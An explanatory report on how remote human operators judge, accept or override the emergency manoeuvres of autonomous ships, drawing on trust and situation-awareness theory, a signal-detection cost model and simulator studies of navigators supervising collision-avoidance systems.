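# How human operators accept or reject an autonomous ship's decisions in an emergency

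## What an operator accepts or rejects when an autonomous ship meets a hazard

An autonomous ship has a navigation system that can choose and carry out manoeuvres itself. Regulators call it a maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS. A human operator, often ashore, is responsible for supervising the ship and can take control of it. When the ship meets a hazard, its system may act before the operator has understood the situation. The operator then accepts the system's decision by approving it or letting it stand, or rejects it by refusing, stopping or replacing it.

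Suppose an uncrewed ferry is carrying passengers across a harbour. Its camera picks up smoke from a boat moored near the landing, and the ferry steers away. An operator ashore has the camera view, a chart showing the ferry's position, and a radio, but does not know whether the boat is on fire or only running an old diesel engine, or whether anyone is on board. The example is invented, but it closely resembles the harbour scenes in *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025), which tested software that picks such manoeuvres for a small research vessel.

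The operator works in a remote operations centre. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* defines this as a place away from the ship from which people can operate some or all of its functions. The code is voluntary and covers cargo ships. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, announced its adoption in May (IMO, 2026). *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) says that staff in these centres monitor ships and, in some situations, steer them. *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* (Krogness) describes a Norwegian system that normally shows the crew ashore only the most critical information, so that they can watch several vessels. When a ship runs into difficulty, the system alerts them and the screens switch to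 a fuller view. The operator may therefore have been watching another vessel when the smoke appeared.

The ferry is somewhat ahead of commercial practice. Krogness mentions three ships whose chief engineer now oversees them all from shore, but their navigators are still waiting for approval to move ashore.

### From detection to takeover

Ordinary collision-avoidance software would register the moored boat as an object with a position and a speed, and could steer around it, but would not recognise that smoke makes the boat more dangerous than its neighbours. Christensen and colleagues therefore add a fast monitor that compares the camera image with the vessel's earlier experience and flags scenes that differ in meaning. A flagged scene raises an alert that notifies the operator and prompts the ship to choose an action.

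In their system, software draws up to 15 short, straight paths across open water on the camera image and numbers them. A vision-language model, which is an AI model that takes in both images and text, picks one number, or zero to hold position. It also writes a few words on what the image shows, what that implies and what the vessel should do. The vessel follows the path at one knot, without replanning, until the operator takes control or the alert clears. This kind of short, cautious action is called a fallback manoeuvre.

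The movement an operator has to judge can be very small. Christensen and colleagues inserted flames and smoke into ten images from the research vessel and simulated the paths chosen by their best-performing model. After a minute, the vessel was on average 3.5 metres further from the fire than at the start. Had it kept its course, it would have ended 4.3 metres closer. Results varied widely, from a gain of 19.5 metres in one scene to a loss of 0.9 metres in another. The simulation left out the roughly 16 seconds the model took to answer.

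While the ferry moves, the operator checks whether there is really a fire, where the ferry's path will lead, and whether the water there is clear. The turn must also comply with the COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, which IMO expects autonomous ships to follow. The COLREGs help the operator decide whether the ferry has turned wrongly across the bow of a passing tug, but they don't specify a distance for passing a burning boat.

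The model's written explanation may help the operator make the assessment, or mislead them. Christensen and colleagues found that models sometimes recommended sensible actions, such as slowing down or keeping clear, even when they had missed the hazard. An operator who reads such a recommendation could wrongly conclude that the system has detected the danger.

After the ship's system chooses a response, the operator accepts or rejects it and sometimes takes control. On the research vessel, pushing the joystick immediately gives the operator at least half the steering authority, which then rises to full control. The researchers ran the whole sequence five times on the water with human operators in a remote operations centre. The hazard was a flag warning of divers, the researchers raised the alert by hand, and the model took about 30 seconds to choose a response. In each run the operator took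 control and brought the vessel to the dock. The trial showed that the equipment works together, but not how well people judge a manoeuvre. It also showed why a takeover alone does not prove a rejection, since an operator who is content with what the ship did may take control simply to dock it.

### Approval, veto and standing override

The effect of the operator's decision depends on what the ship does before the operator responds. Under an approval arrangement, the ferry proposes to steer away and waits for approval. Under a veto arrangement, it announces the turn and makes it unless the operator objects within a set time, such as ten seconds. Under a standing override, the ferry turns immediately and the operator can take control at any moment.

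When a manoeuvre needs the operator's approval, silence holds it back. This is not always the safe result, since a ferry that waits for permission may be getting closer to the smoke. Under a veto or a standing override, the ship moves the same way whether the operator does nothing or says yes, so silence counts as acceptance in both. Strictly speaking, though, people accept only what they knowingly allow, and an operator who missed the alert has decided nothing. The ship's track looks the same whether the operator knowingly allowed the manoeuvre or missed the alert, so an investigator would need other evidence to tell which happened, such as a record of what the operator was looking at.

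Scales of human control over machines go back at least to 1978, when Sheridan and Verplank published a ten-level scale for supervising them. Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, place the human effectively in control up to level six and the automation in control from level seven. On their account, an operator who can veto a proposed action is still in control, and the system is not autonomous. This distinction is useful for assigning responsibility but less useful for describing what happens in the control room, because the ship's choice stands if the operator has no time to veto it.

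One ship can combine arrangements. Christensen and colleagues give their vessel a standing override for the fallback manoeuvre but require human approval for any change to the voyage plan. The ferry could avoid the smoke by itself but would need approval to take its passengers to a different quay.

The best-known classification of autonomous ships does not settle which arrangement applies. When IMO reviewed its existing rules, it used four degrees of autonomy:

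1. Seafarers on board operate a ship that has some automated processes and decision support.
2. People elsewhere control the ship remotely, with seafarers on board.
3. People elsewhere control the ship remotely, with no seafarers on board.
4. The ship is fully autonomous: its operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

The ferry has features of two degrees. It has no crew and an operator ashore can steer it, as in degree three, but it chose its own turn, as in degree four. Rødseth and Wennersberg object to such scales in general. In their view, a function is either autonomous under given conditions or it is not, and whether the operator is on the bridge or ashore affects only how long a response takes. IMO's new Code instead uses modes of operation, which describe whether each function runs autonomously or remotely, with or without people on board.

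### The four outcomes

Whatever the arrangement, the ship's decision is safe or unsafe and the operator accepts or rejects it. For the ferry, the four combinations might look like this:

| | The ship's decision is safe | The ship's decision is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator accepts** | Right acceptance: the ferry turns into clear water and the operator lets it continue. | Wrong acceptance: the ferry turns towards a swimmer its camera missed, and the operator lets it continue. |
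| **Operator rejects** | Wrong rejection: the operator takes the smoke for engine exhaust and steers back past a burning boat. | Right rejection: the operator sees the swimmer and stops the ferry. |

These labels depend on how safe the decision was, not on what happened afterwards. An operator who rejects the decision and steers back past the burning boat is still wrong to reject it, even if nobody is harmed.

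A count of correct answers can hide the errors that matter most. If a ship chooses safely in 95 emergencies out of 100, an operator who accepts every decision without checking is right 95 times but also accepts all five unsafe decisions. An experiment in which the ship is always right cannot distinguish this operator from a careful one. An operator who always overrides the ship at the first alert accepts no unsafe decisions but also rejects every safe one.

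Rejecting the ship's action also carries a risk, because the operator has to choose another one. The operator is right to stop the ferry short of the swimmer, but backing it into a pier afterwards is a separate, bad decision.

### What an emergency changes

On a routine crossing an operator who doubts a course change can study the chart and wait a minute. Rødseth and Wennersberg offer a simple way to express what happens when that minute is missing. Their maximum response time, $T_{MR}$, is the time the operator needs to understand the situation well enough to control the ship safely. Their minimum deadline, $T_{DL}$, is the shortest time ahead for which the automation can reliably predict that it will not need the operator. Safe autonomous operation requires, at the least, that

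$$T_{DL} > T_{MR}$$

Sudden smoke can break this condition. A ferry travelling at four knots covers about two metres a second, so it would reach a burning boat 60 metres ahead in about half a minute. Rødseth and Wennersberg think it very likely that an operator in a remote operations centre needs less than a minute, but they rely partly on car-driving experiments in which seven seconds seemed to be enough. Christensen and colleagues cite early experiments on automated inland vessels suggesting that operators need more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. If the operator needs 50 seconds rather than 20, the half minute runs out before they have a real choice. A fallback manoeuvre is partly meant to give the operator more time.

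The software also takes some of the available time. Among the 2025 models that Christensen and colleagues tested on still images, one of the fastest that performed well took about six seconds to interpret a scene and scored 0.83 out of 1 for describing the hazard, its implications and a suitable response. The highest scorer reached 0.87 but took almost a minute. That small gain in understanding is hardly worth the wait when a ferry is approaching a fire.

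The operator also works from partial information. A camera shows smoke only within its frame, and heat, smells and shouts may never reach the control room. The operator can fill some of these gaps by radio if there is time to ask and somebody answers.

Fires near a ferry are rare, too, so operators and developers get little practice with them. Christensen and colleagues used an image generator to create their fire scenes because staging real ones would have been dangerous or impractical. An operator who has watched the ferry give way correctly to hundreds of other vessels has some evidence of how it will handle the next crossing encounter, but little evidence of how it will respond to smoke.

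Even with more time and a better view, there may be no clearly correct action. With a person in the water, the vessel might stop close by to help or steer away to avoid causing injury, and sensible people will disagree about which is better. Christensen and colleagues therefore asked at least 11 people per scene which paths were acceptable and which was best, and allowed up to three "best" answers where opinion split. This complicates the table of outcomes, because an operator who replaces one safe turn with another has technically made a wrong rejection, even though the change may have lost only a few seconds.

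### Hazards outside the ship and failures of its own systems

Smoke from a moored boat is a hazard outside the ferry, so the operator can mostly rely on the displays and judge whether the turn is a good response. A dead camera or a false satellite position is a failure in the ferry's own systems. If the position is false, the chart may show the ferry in mid-channel while the camera shows a quay wall, and the operator has to decide which to believe before judging any manoeuvre.

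Engineers call the conditions in which an autonomous function should work as intended its operational design domain. For the ferry, these might be a sheltered harbour, wind below a set speed and a working camera. IMO takes into account both internal events, such as the failure of a component, and external factors, such as weather and geography, so a ship can leave its domain because of a change in its surroundings or in the ship itself.

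An autonomous system can also make a wrong decision when every component works. Neurohr and colleagues use two car-industry standards to distinguish risks from system failures from risks caused by a system's limits or an inadequate specification. A broken camera is an example of the first kind, while the second includes software that mistakes a swimmer for a buoy even though the camera is working. The second kind is harder for an operator to catch because there may be no fault alarm.

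The ship's behaviour may not reveal which kind of trouble it has. The research vessel of Christensen and colleagues holds position when the model selects this as the best response, when the model fails to respond in time, or when the software finds no clear path. In the last two cases the system notifies the operations centre. This notice matters because holding position near a fire may be the model's selected response, or it may mean that nothing on board has assessed the fire.

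If the signal drops while an operator is taking over the research vessel, control reverts to the automation. The ship then continues its manoeuvre as if the operator had accepted it, even if the operator was about to reject it.

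## How theories of trust and attention explain the decision

An operator may wrongly accept a ferry's course towards a swimmer because they never looked at the camera picture, or because they saw a dark shape in the water and assumed the ferry had detected it too. The cause matters because a louder alarm might prevent the first error but would not prevent the second.

Most theories of such errors come from research on factories and cockpits. There is less research on ships, especially on trust. Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Safety and efficiency of human-MASS interactions*, reviewed 105 studies of people and autonomous ships and found a noticeable gap in research on how trust relates to safety. Much of what the theories imply about the ferry is therefore prediction.

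### The monitor's impossible task

In *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about process plants, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers who think operators are unreliable automate what they can and leave people the tasks they can't automate. People must then check that the automation works and take over, or call someone who can, when it doesn't.

Bainbridge doubted that people could monitor an automated system effectively. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep paying attention to a screen for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Operators also cannot check in real time that a computer is following its rules, because it is used to make decisions faster than a person can and to weigh more factors. They can only judge whether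 its decisions look "acceptable", and if human judgement was too poor to make those decisions, it is a doubtful basis for accepting them.

This applies more to some of the ferry's decisions than to others. An operator can hardly recalculate a safe course among six moving vessels, but may well recognise a swimmer that the software has mistaken for a buoy.

Taking over is hard partly because manual skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator may handle the ferry like a beginner. If the ferry swings too far, they won't know whether a thruster is faulty or they pushed the joystick too hard. They also lack a feel for the situation. Bainbridge noted that plant operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to learn what the process was doing. An operator who has to act at once has little information to go on. Yet something is usually already wrong when they take over, so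 they need more skill than normal and a lighter workload.

On this account, operators would often accept wrong decisions during long quiet periods, and would often manoeuvre poorly after rejecting a decision. Bainbridge also quotes Sinaiko's 1972 observation that people let a computer do most of the work when loads were light but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. If that holds at sea, operators will override the ship most often when they are least able to improve on its decisions.

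Her remedies concern the machine as much as the person. If operators must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace that they can follow, even if that is somewhat less efficient. Its failures should also be obvious. If a ferry steers against a weakening thruster without alerting the operator, the fault stays hidden until the ferry can no longer compensate.

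### Relying too much or too little

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named three ways people handle automation badly. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting it or using it too little. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how people will perform as a result. For example, a manager who gives one operator six ferries because the software rarely needs help may be creating the conditions for an error that investigators will blame on the operator.

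Operators who misuse automation, by relying on it too much, should tend to accept decisions they ought to reject. Those who disuse it, by relying on it too little, should tend to reject decisions they ought to accept. Both terms describe how an operator works over time rather than a single decision, so an operator who never checks the ferry is misusing it even on days when every turn is safe.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the hazard is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a monitor catches every fire and wrongly flags only one harmless scene in 100. If one scene in 10,000 contains a fire, the operator will see about 100 false alerts for each real one. By the time a real alert comes, they may have stopped believing the alerts. If the ferry needs approval to turn away from the fire, they may withhold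 it, and if the ferry turns by itself, they may cancel the turn because they assume it is another needless detour.

Two habits, complacency and automation bias, lead operators to misuse automation. Complacency is checking automation less than the risk warrants because it has worked well so far. A complacent operator does not open the camera view, for example. Automation bias is using the machine's output as a substitute for looking for evidence. An operator with this bias may open the camera view but then read the ferry's explanation that the water ahead is clear and check nothing else.

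The evidence suggests that complacency depends more on working conditions than on character. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See review experiments in which people with several tasks missed failures of highly reliable automation, whereas people who only had to watch it caught almost all of them. People with several tasks also missed failures when they were experienced pilots and when faults were rarer. A questionnaire meant to identify complacent people was a poor guide to who would miss failures. In one experiment, people who scored high for complacency detected 53.4% of failures, while low scorers detected only 18.7%. In another, people detected substantially more of the later failures after doing the monitoring by hand for ten minutes. Even a conscientious operator who watches five ferries works under the conditions in which people missed failures.

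### Trust that fits the situation

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They distinguish this attitude from the beliefs that shape it and the behaviour that may follow. Song and colleagues instead define trust in autonomous ships as a belief about what the system can do, which in Lee and See's scheme comes one step before trust. Acceptance doesn't prove trust either, since an operator who distrusts a turn may run out of time to stop it.

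Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Too much trust tends to lead to misuse, and too little to disuse. But an operator whose trust is right on average may know only that 95% of the ferry's manoeuvres are safe, which gives them no reason to reject one rather than another. Lee and See therefore also require resolution, which is how finely trust varies with capability, and specificity, which is whether trust applies to particular functions and moments. An operator with specific trust relies on the ferry to handle crossing traffic but becomes wary when smoke appears or spray covers the lens.

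Some evidence suggests that people can distrust one automated function while still trusting others. In simulated process plants, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. A ferry's functions are harder to tell apart from ashore, because the operator sees only the turn they produce together.

Operators can base their trust on what the system has done, how it works or what its designers built it to do. A record of uneventful crossings gives operators little reason to trust the system during a ferry's first fire, so knowing that the designers tested the software on fires would be more useful.

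Operators' decisions also depend on their self-confidence. People who trust the automation little and themselves a lot prefer manual control. That confidence can be unfounded. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people rated their own ability above that of an automatic system that copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well. In another, students were more confident than pilots and handed fewer tasks to the automation. An experiment that uses students as ferry operators might therefore find more overrides than working operators would make.

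Distrust can sustain itself because, as Lee and See point out, people cannot observe automation that carries out actions unless they let it act. An operator who overrides the ferry's turn never sees where it would have led. If the turn was the right choice, the operator may still remember avoiding a danger, and nothing on the screen shows otherwise.

### What the operator notices and understands

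Situation awareness theory starts with the scene rather than the operator's attitude to the machine. In the standard account, published in 1995, the American engineer Mica Endsley distinguishes three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and foreseeing what will happen next. For ships, Song and colleagues apply the same three levels to the autonomous system as well as the operator.

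Each level of awareness can fail separately. An operator who does not see the swimmer accepts a turn they would otherwise have stopped. One who sees smoke but takes it for diesel exhaust may reject a turn that was needed. A third understands that the boat is burning but does not foresee that the wind will carry the smoke across the ferry's new path. Poor awareness makes the operator's decision less likely to be safe, but it does not consistently favour acceptance or rejection. An operator who understands the scene can still choose badly.

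Adams and Pew, in *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit*, add that building and maintaining awareness takes effort, which competes with the task in hand. An operator who is already steering one ferry has less attention left to work out why another has turned.

In 1976 the psychologist Ulric Neisser described perception as a cycle. What a person already knows directs where they look, and what they find changes what they expect and so where they look next. An operator who expects an old diesel engine looks for an exhaust pipe, while one who has just read the word "fire" in an alert looks for flames and people on deck. The theory predicts that a first interpretation will persist unless the operator happens to look at something that contradicts it. If the ferry's explanation supplies that interpretation, the operator's check is less independent than it seems.

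A remote operator also has less information about the ship. In *What factors may influence decision-making*, Lynch, Banks and colleagues (2022) reviewed research on uncrewed vehicles to draw lessons for ships, and applied the resulting model to a drone accident. They expect operators ashore to lose "ship sense", the knowledge that navigators get from feeling the vessel move and looking out at the water. On a long, uneventful passage, an operator may also become bored and stop following what the ship is doing. In an emergency, they would then have to catch up before they could judge the ship's decisions. Lynch and colleagues also warn that sending too much data ashore may overload the operator.

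### The decision as signal detection

Signal detection theory describes how people decide whether a faint signal is present among noise. Here the signal is an unsafe manoeuvre, and the operator reports it by rejecting the manoeuvre. Rejecting an unsafe manoeuvre is a hit, accepting one is a miss, and rejecting a safe one is a false alarm.

The theory distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well the operator can tell unsafe manoeuvres from safe ones, from the criterion, which is how much evidence of danger they want before rejecting a manoeuvre. A count of errors combines the two. Awareness mostly affects sensitivity, and trust mostly affects the criterion. An operator who loses trust but has the same view of the harbour will reject more manoeuvres, both unsafe and safe.

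In an invented example, a ship makes 1,000 manoeuvres, of which 50 are unsafe. The operator rejects 80% of the unsafe manoeuvres and 20% of the safe ones. The operator therefore correctly rejects 40 unsafe manoeuvres and wrongly accepts 10, but also rejects 190 of the 950 safe ones. In total, the operator takes over 230 times, and 190 of those takeovers are unnecessary.

Assume that every accepted unsafe manoeuvre causes harm and that no accepted safe one does. Without an operator there are 50 harms. With one, there are the 10 from wrong acceptances plus any that the takeovers cause. If $p$ is the share of takeovers that cause harm, the total is

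$$10 + 230p$$

At 10%, the total is 33 and the operator has made the ship safer. At 25% it is 67.5, and the ship would have been safer alone. The break-even point is where the total equals 50:

$$p = \frac{40}{230} \approx 17\%$$

Of the 230 manoeuvres the operator rejected, 40 (about 17%) would have caused harm if left alone. The takeovers therefore reduce harm only if fewer than 40 of them go wrong. Overriding the ship can increase harm even when the operator catches four out of five unsafe manoeuvres, because safe manoeuvres are so much more common that a modest rate of false alarms produces most of the takeovers.

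Rejecting only the unsafe manoeuvres becomes harder as the ship improves. If only 10 manoeuvres in 1,000 are unsafe and the operator performs as before, the operator rejects 8 correctly and 198 wrongly, and the break-even point falls to about 4%. Bainbridge similarly concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

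The table compares the first operator with two others on the original ship. The second has the same sensitivity but trusts the ship more, and so rejects only 5% of safe manoeuvres. If the evidence follows equally wide bell curves for safe and unsafe manoeuvres, as the theory usually assumes, this operator rejects about 52% of the unsafe ones. The third has better information, and rejects 90% of unsafe manoeuvres and 10% of safe ones.

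| | Right rejections | Wrong rejections | Break-even point | Harms if 10% of takeovers go wrong | Harms if 25% go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First operator** | 40 | 190 | 17% | 33 | 67.5 |
| **More trusting operator** | 26 | 48 | 35% | 32 | 43 |
| **Better-informed operator** | 45 | 95 | 32% | 19 | 40 |

The more trusting operator lets through 24 unsafe manoeuvres instead of 10. When takeovers are risky, the extra trust still means fewer deaths or less damage overall, because the operator takes over far less often. When takeovers are fairly safe, it makes almost no difference. Better information helps in both cases.

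Under the same assumptions, an operator should reject a manoeuvre if it is more likely to cause harm than taking over would be. The operator's trust in the ship sets their initial estimate of the manoeuvre's risk, which they should revise based on what they see and understand. Their self-confidence shapes their estimate of the risk of taking over. Operators who overrate their own ship-handling will override too often, even if their trust is well calibrated and they have a perfect view of the situation.

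The break-even point depends on the example's assumptions. If only half of the accepted unsafe manoeuvres caused harm, the ship alone would cause 25 harms and the break-even point would drop to about 9%. The calculation also counts all harms equally. If a typical takeover accident scrapes a pier and a typical wrong acceptance injures a swimmer, the break-even point would be well above 17%.

It also treats the risk of a takeover as fixed, although designers can reduce it. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for plants that can stop simply and cheaply, and contrasted them with an aircraft, which has to be kept flying. A ferry is like such a plant in calm, empty water, where an operator who only has to press "stop" can do little damage, but it is more like the aircraft in a strong current or among other vessels.

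### Where the theories disagree

Suppose an operator cancels the ship's correct turn and steers back past a burning boat. Under Lee and See's theory, the cause may be distrust, perhaps after a week of needless detours. Under Endsley's, the operator may have misread the smoke. Both explanations predict more wrong rejections, so counting them can't show which explanation is right.

How often an operator rejects unsafe manoeuvres can help show why they wrongly reject safe ones. If the cause is distrust, they should also reject more unsafe manoeuvres, but if it is poor awareness, they should reject fewer, or at least no more. An experiment could also change one cause at a time by telling some operators that the ferry has an excellent record and giving others a second camera. The good record should reduce both right and wrong rejections, while the second camera should reduce wrong rejections without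 adding wrong acceptances. Researchers would need to ask about trust and about the scene before the operator decides, because people who have just overridden a machine may adjust their account of both to fit their decision.

Trust and attention probably interact. Lee and See argue that people rely on trust when they cannot fully understand the automation, and that a general tendency to trust matters most in ambiguous situations. If so, trust should predict rejections strongly when the camera shows only haze and weakly when it shows flames. If trust predicts rejections equally well in both cases, operators are not using what they see.

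The theories also differ on how workload affects the decision. Sinaiko's observation implies that busy operators override more, while the complacency experiments suggest that they check less and let failures pass. Both could be true if the effect depends on where the work comes from. An operator busy watching four other ferries may leave this one to its automation, while an operator struggling with this ferry's emergency may want to take control. To test this, an experiment would have to vary the two kinds of workload separately.

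Researchers also dispute whether complacency is a fault. Lee and See report Moray's argument that an operator who seldom checks reliable automation may be weighing the effort of checking against the chance of a failure. On that view, an operator with a sensible policy will still miss some failures. If operators respond to risk by checking the ferry more often once they learn that its camera has become unreliable, that supports Moray's explanation. If they keep checking as rarely as before, complacency is the better description.

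## Simulator experiments on whether supervisors reject the right manoeuvres

To count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, researchers need a ship that sometimes makes bad decisions, participants who can stop it, and agreement on which manoeuvres they should stop. One experiment, in a simulated Norwegian fjord, met all three conditions. In other simulator studies, navigators received advice or only watched, and their reactions help to explain the errors made in the fjord experiment. In all these studies the hazard was a possible collision with another ship, and none included a fire, a person overboard or a lost signal.

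### Fifty-six encounters in Storfjorden

Seven second-year deck officers supervised an 80-metre container ship in Storfjorden, where coastal ferries leave every half hour. Each officer went through the same eight encounters in random order, for a total of 56 runs. They knew simulators well but had not worked with an autonomous navigation system before. The researchers chose difficult encounters from records of 1,010 real ferry crossings. In several of the real encounters, a ship had departed from the COLREGs.

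Each run started with an alert, and the officer came onto the bridge and learned that the ship had detected a possible conflict. A chart showed the original route as a solid line and the ship's intended detour as a dotted red one. Sometimes the ship instead proposed to keep its course and speed, for example because the other vessel had to give way. The ship began a detour one to two minutes after the alert unless the officer vetoed it by taking control. This interval was a compromise, because an earlier alert would have given the officer more time to think, but the ship would have had to predict traffic further ahead and would have raised more false alarms.

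The researchers drew the detours in advance instead of having navigation software choose them, and they made some dangerous or merely poor. Every officer therefore judged the same decisions, which would be hard to arrange with a live system. But the officers saw only errors that the researchers had thought of. Real software might also overlook a vessel, and the chart in this experiment did not show which vessels the ship had taken into account.

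Three experts independently assessed the proposed manoeuvres. The researchers' method excludes encounters where the experts disagree about whether the officer should intervene. When the experts thought intervention was necessary, intervening in time counted as a right rejection, and intervening too late or not at all counted as a wrong acceptance.

### How often the officers were wrong

Across the 56 runs, the officers happened to make as many correct rejections as correct acceptances, and as many wrong rejections as wrong acceptances. These counts are possible only if four encounters needed an intervention and four did not.

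One officer wrongly intervened in three encounters, and five officers wrongly intervened in a single encounter. Even if the first officer was one of those five, the group made at least seven wrong rejections, and so at least seven wrong acceptances as well.

| | Experts saw no need to intervene (28 runs) | Experts saw a need to intervene (28 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| **Officer accepts** | Right acceptances: at most 21 | Wrong acceptances: at least 7 |
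| **Officer rejects** | Wrong rejections: at least 7 | Right rejections: at most 21 |

The officers were therefore wrong in at least a quarter of the runs, compared with half if they had never touched the controls.

The officers differed a great deal. The one with three wrong rejections intervened in seven of the eight encounters and caught all four bad manoeuvres. Another intervened only twice and missed at least two of the four. These two may have understood the traffic equally well and differed only in their criterion, meaning how much evidence they wanted before intervening. The most accurate officer did well at stopping bad manoeuvres and at leaving good ones alone. A different criterion cannot explain that, so this officer was either better at telling good manoeuvres from bad or lucky.

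A perfect record could plausibly be luck, because each officer faced only four bad manoeuvres. An officer who misses half of all bad manoeuvres in the long run has a one-in-16 chance of catching all four. Among seven such officers, the chance that at least one catches all four is about 36%.

The results also differed between encounters. In one, all seven officers rightly intervened. In another, where a ferry gave way to a large cruise ship although the COLREGs required the ferry to hold its course, five wrongly intervened. Two of those five takeovers brought the container ship uncomfortably close to another vessel. Interviews afterwards showed that the officers had not noticed this and believed they had handled the situation well. They also never learned what the autonomous system would have done, which is Lee and See's point about people who override a machine.

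The researchers concluded that officers supervise well in simple traffic and worse in complex traffic. When a single ship is crossing, a turn to starboard (the right) is fairly easy to interpret, because it suggests that the autonomous ship has detected the other vessel and is giving way. With several vessels nearby, the same turn could have several reasons. Complexity is a plausible explanation, but the eight encounters also differed in many other ways. The officers' ratings of how well they understood the ship's reasoning showed no clear link to how often they intervened or how often they were right, though with seven officers only a very strong link would have been detectable.

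The count of wrong rejections overstates how often officers thought a good manoeuvre was bad. Several officers who intervened unnecessarily said they wanted to carry out the manoeuvre as quickly as possible. They agreed with the manoeuvre but had no way to tell the ship to start it early, so they took control. A button for immediate approval would have let them start early without taking control, and would have let the researchers separate impatience from disagreement.

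### A ship that is wrong half the time

Half of the ship's decisions in the Storfjorden experiment needed correcting, a much higher error rate than an owner would accept in service. The experiment needed a high rate because the seven officers would otherwise have seen very few bad manoeuvres, but it also makes supervision look more useful than it might be in service.

The ship in the earlier example makes 1,000 manoeuvres, 50 of them unsafe. If its operators did as well as the Storfjorden officers can have done at best, they would reject 75% of the unsafe manoeuvres and 25% of the safe ones. That would be about 38 right rejections and 238 wrong ones, or more than six wrong rejections for every right one. In the simulator, right rejections could have outnumbered wrong ones by three to one. On the same assumptions as before, supervision would reduce harm only if fewer than about 14% of takeovers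 caused harm. Two close passes in five takeovers are not encouraging, although a close pass is not a collision and most officers had misjudged that encounter.

Real operators would probably adapt to how often the ship makes bad decisions. Someone who has watched 200 good manoeuvres in a row will be slower to intervene than an officer who has just seen two bad ones out of three, and so will reject fewer good manoeuvres and accept more bad ones. It is hard to estimate how many more from Storfjorden, because an officer there could work out after a few runs that the ship needed watching.

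Because of the alert, the officers also knew when to look. They never had to notice trouble after hours of uneventful sailing, which Bainbridge thought people could not do. Their error rate therefore applies to operators who already know that something may be wrong. If a ship makes a bad decision without raising an alert, its operator has the harder task of noticing the problem unprompted.

### Advice that navigators could ignore

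When software only advises, people must act to follow its advice, and doing nothing means ignoring it. *Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation* (Aylward, Weber and colleagues, 2022) studied this arrangement with 19 Swedish navigators. Seven were fourth-year students, and the others included officers, pilots and instructors.

The software, made by Wärtsilä, suggests a change of course or speed, and can play a suggestion forward on the chart to show where the ships would end up if the others held their course and speed. Three navigators at a time sailed three ships in the same simulated waters for about 25 minutes. Each navigator sailed three scenarios, some with the advice and some without, but never the same scenario both ways. The weather was calm and the visibility good.

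*Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation* (Weber, Aylward and colleagues, 2022), a longer report on the same experiment, gives the counts. Before each run, the navigators had about ten minutes to study the traffic and write down what they planned to do. In 40 of 55 cases, the plan matched the software's main suggestion. Over half of these matches were loose, typically because the navigator meant to make the same kind of manoeuvre later and more sharply. According to one passage, the instructor switched on the advice after the navigators had written their plans, but another passage lists the advice among the information they could use. If some navigators saw the advice before writing their plans, the matches are weaker evidence that they would have chosen the same manoeuvres on their own.

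A navigator who follows the software's suggestion may have already planned the same manoeuvre, so runs in which the plan and the advice differed are better evidence of whether the advice had an influence. Weber and colleagues compared the navigators' plans, the software's suggestions and the ships' tracks, and watched screen recordings where the tracks left doubt. They judged that the advice probably influenced the manoeuvre in 11 cases, possibly influenced it in two, and did not influence it in 16.

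The classification of navigators as influenced or uninfluenced is rough. Navigators counted as uninfluenced if they carried out a plan that no suggestion supported, but only 15 of the 55 plans differed from the main suggestion. The mismatch may arise because the software updated its suggestions during each run, while the researchers compared the plans only with the initial ones. At least some of the 11 influenced navigators changed only their timing or the size of the turn, since only seven of the 58 runs, with and without advice, ended in a manoeuvre unlike the one planned.

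In group interviews, the navigators said they used the advice mainly as a "thought checker" for their own plans. They also valued the function that showed how a manoeuvre would unfold, because with ordinary radar and charts they have to imagine much of this. They were less interested in having the software decide for them, and all agreed that an algorithm cannot have good seamanship.

Navigators who disagreed with a suggestion early in a scenario tended to dismiss the software, and some called it potentially dangerous. Those whose plan matched the early suggestions were more forgiving of odd ones later. If supervisors of autonomous ships react in the same way, they could override a ship that erred in its first week, even when it is right, and overlook later errors by an equally reliable ship that started well. The evidence is thin because it comes from what people said in a group rather than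 from an experiment that varied the order of good and bad advice. The participants also favoured such advice from the start, with 15 of the 19 positive or very positive about it and none negative.

The software could display a full 360-degree turn as a last resort, but it did not label the turn as an emergency manoeuvre, and some navigators took it for an ordinary suggestion. An operator who makes this mistake may reject the turn as absurd or accept it as routine, without judging it as a last resort.

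### Who decides which manoeuvre is right

In one of the Swedish scenarios, a ship was overtaking a second vessel while a third approached head-on from about 12 nautical miles away. The COLREGs tell both ships in a head-on meeting to turn to starboard, but the software advised the overtaking ship to turn to port, which would have kept it away from land and traffic. Only one navigator had considered this. At the same time, the software advised the oncoming ship to turn to starboard, towards the same side. Weber and colleagues point out that two ships following this advice could have created a new crossing situation. They also note that the head-on rule arguably does not apply yet at that distance.

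Competent navigators could reasonably disagree about whether a supervisor should have stopped that port turn, and if they did, the Storfjorden method would have excluded the encounter. This prevents officers from losing marks over a matter of taste, but it leaves only the clearer cases. The officers made errors in at least a quarter of runs, all on manoeuvres about which experts agreed. Operators at sea will also have to judge manoeuvres about which experts disagree.

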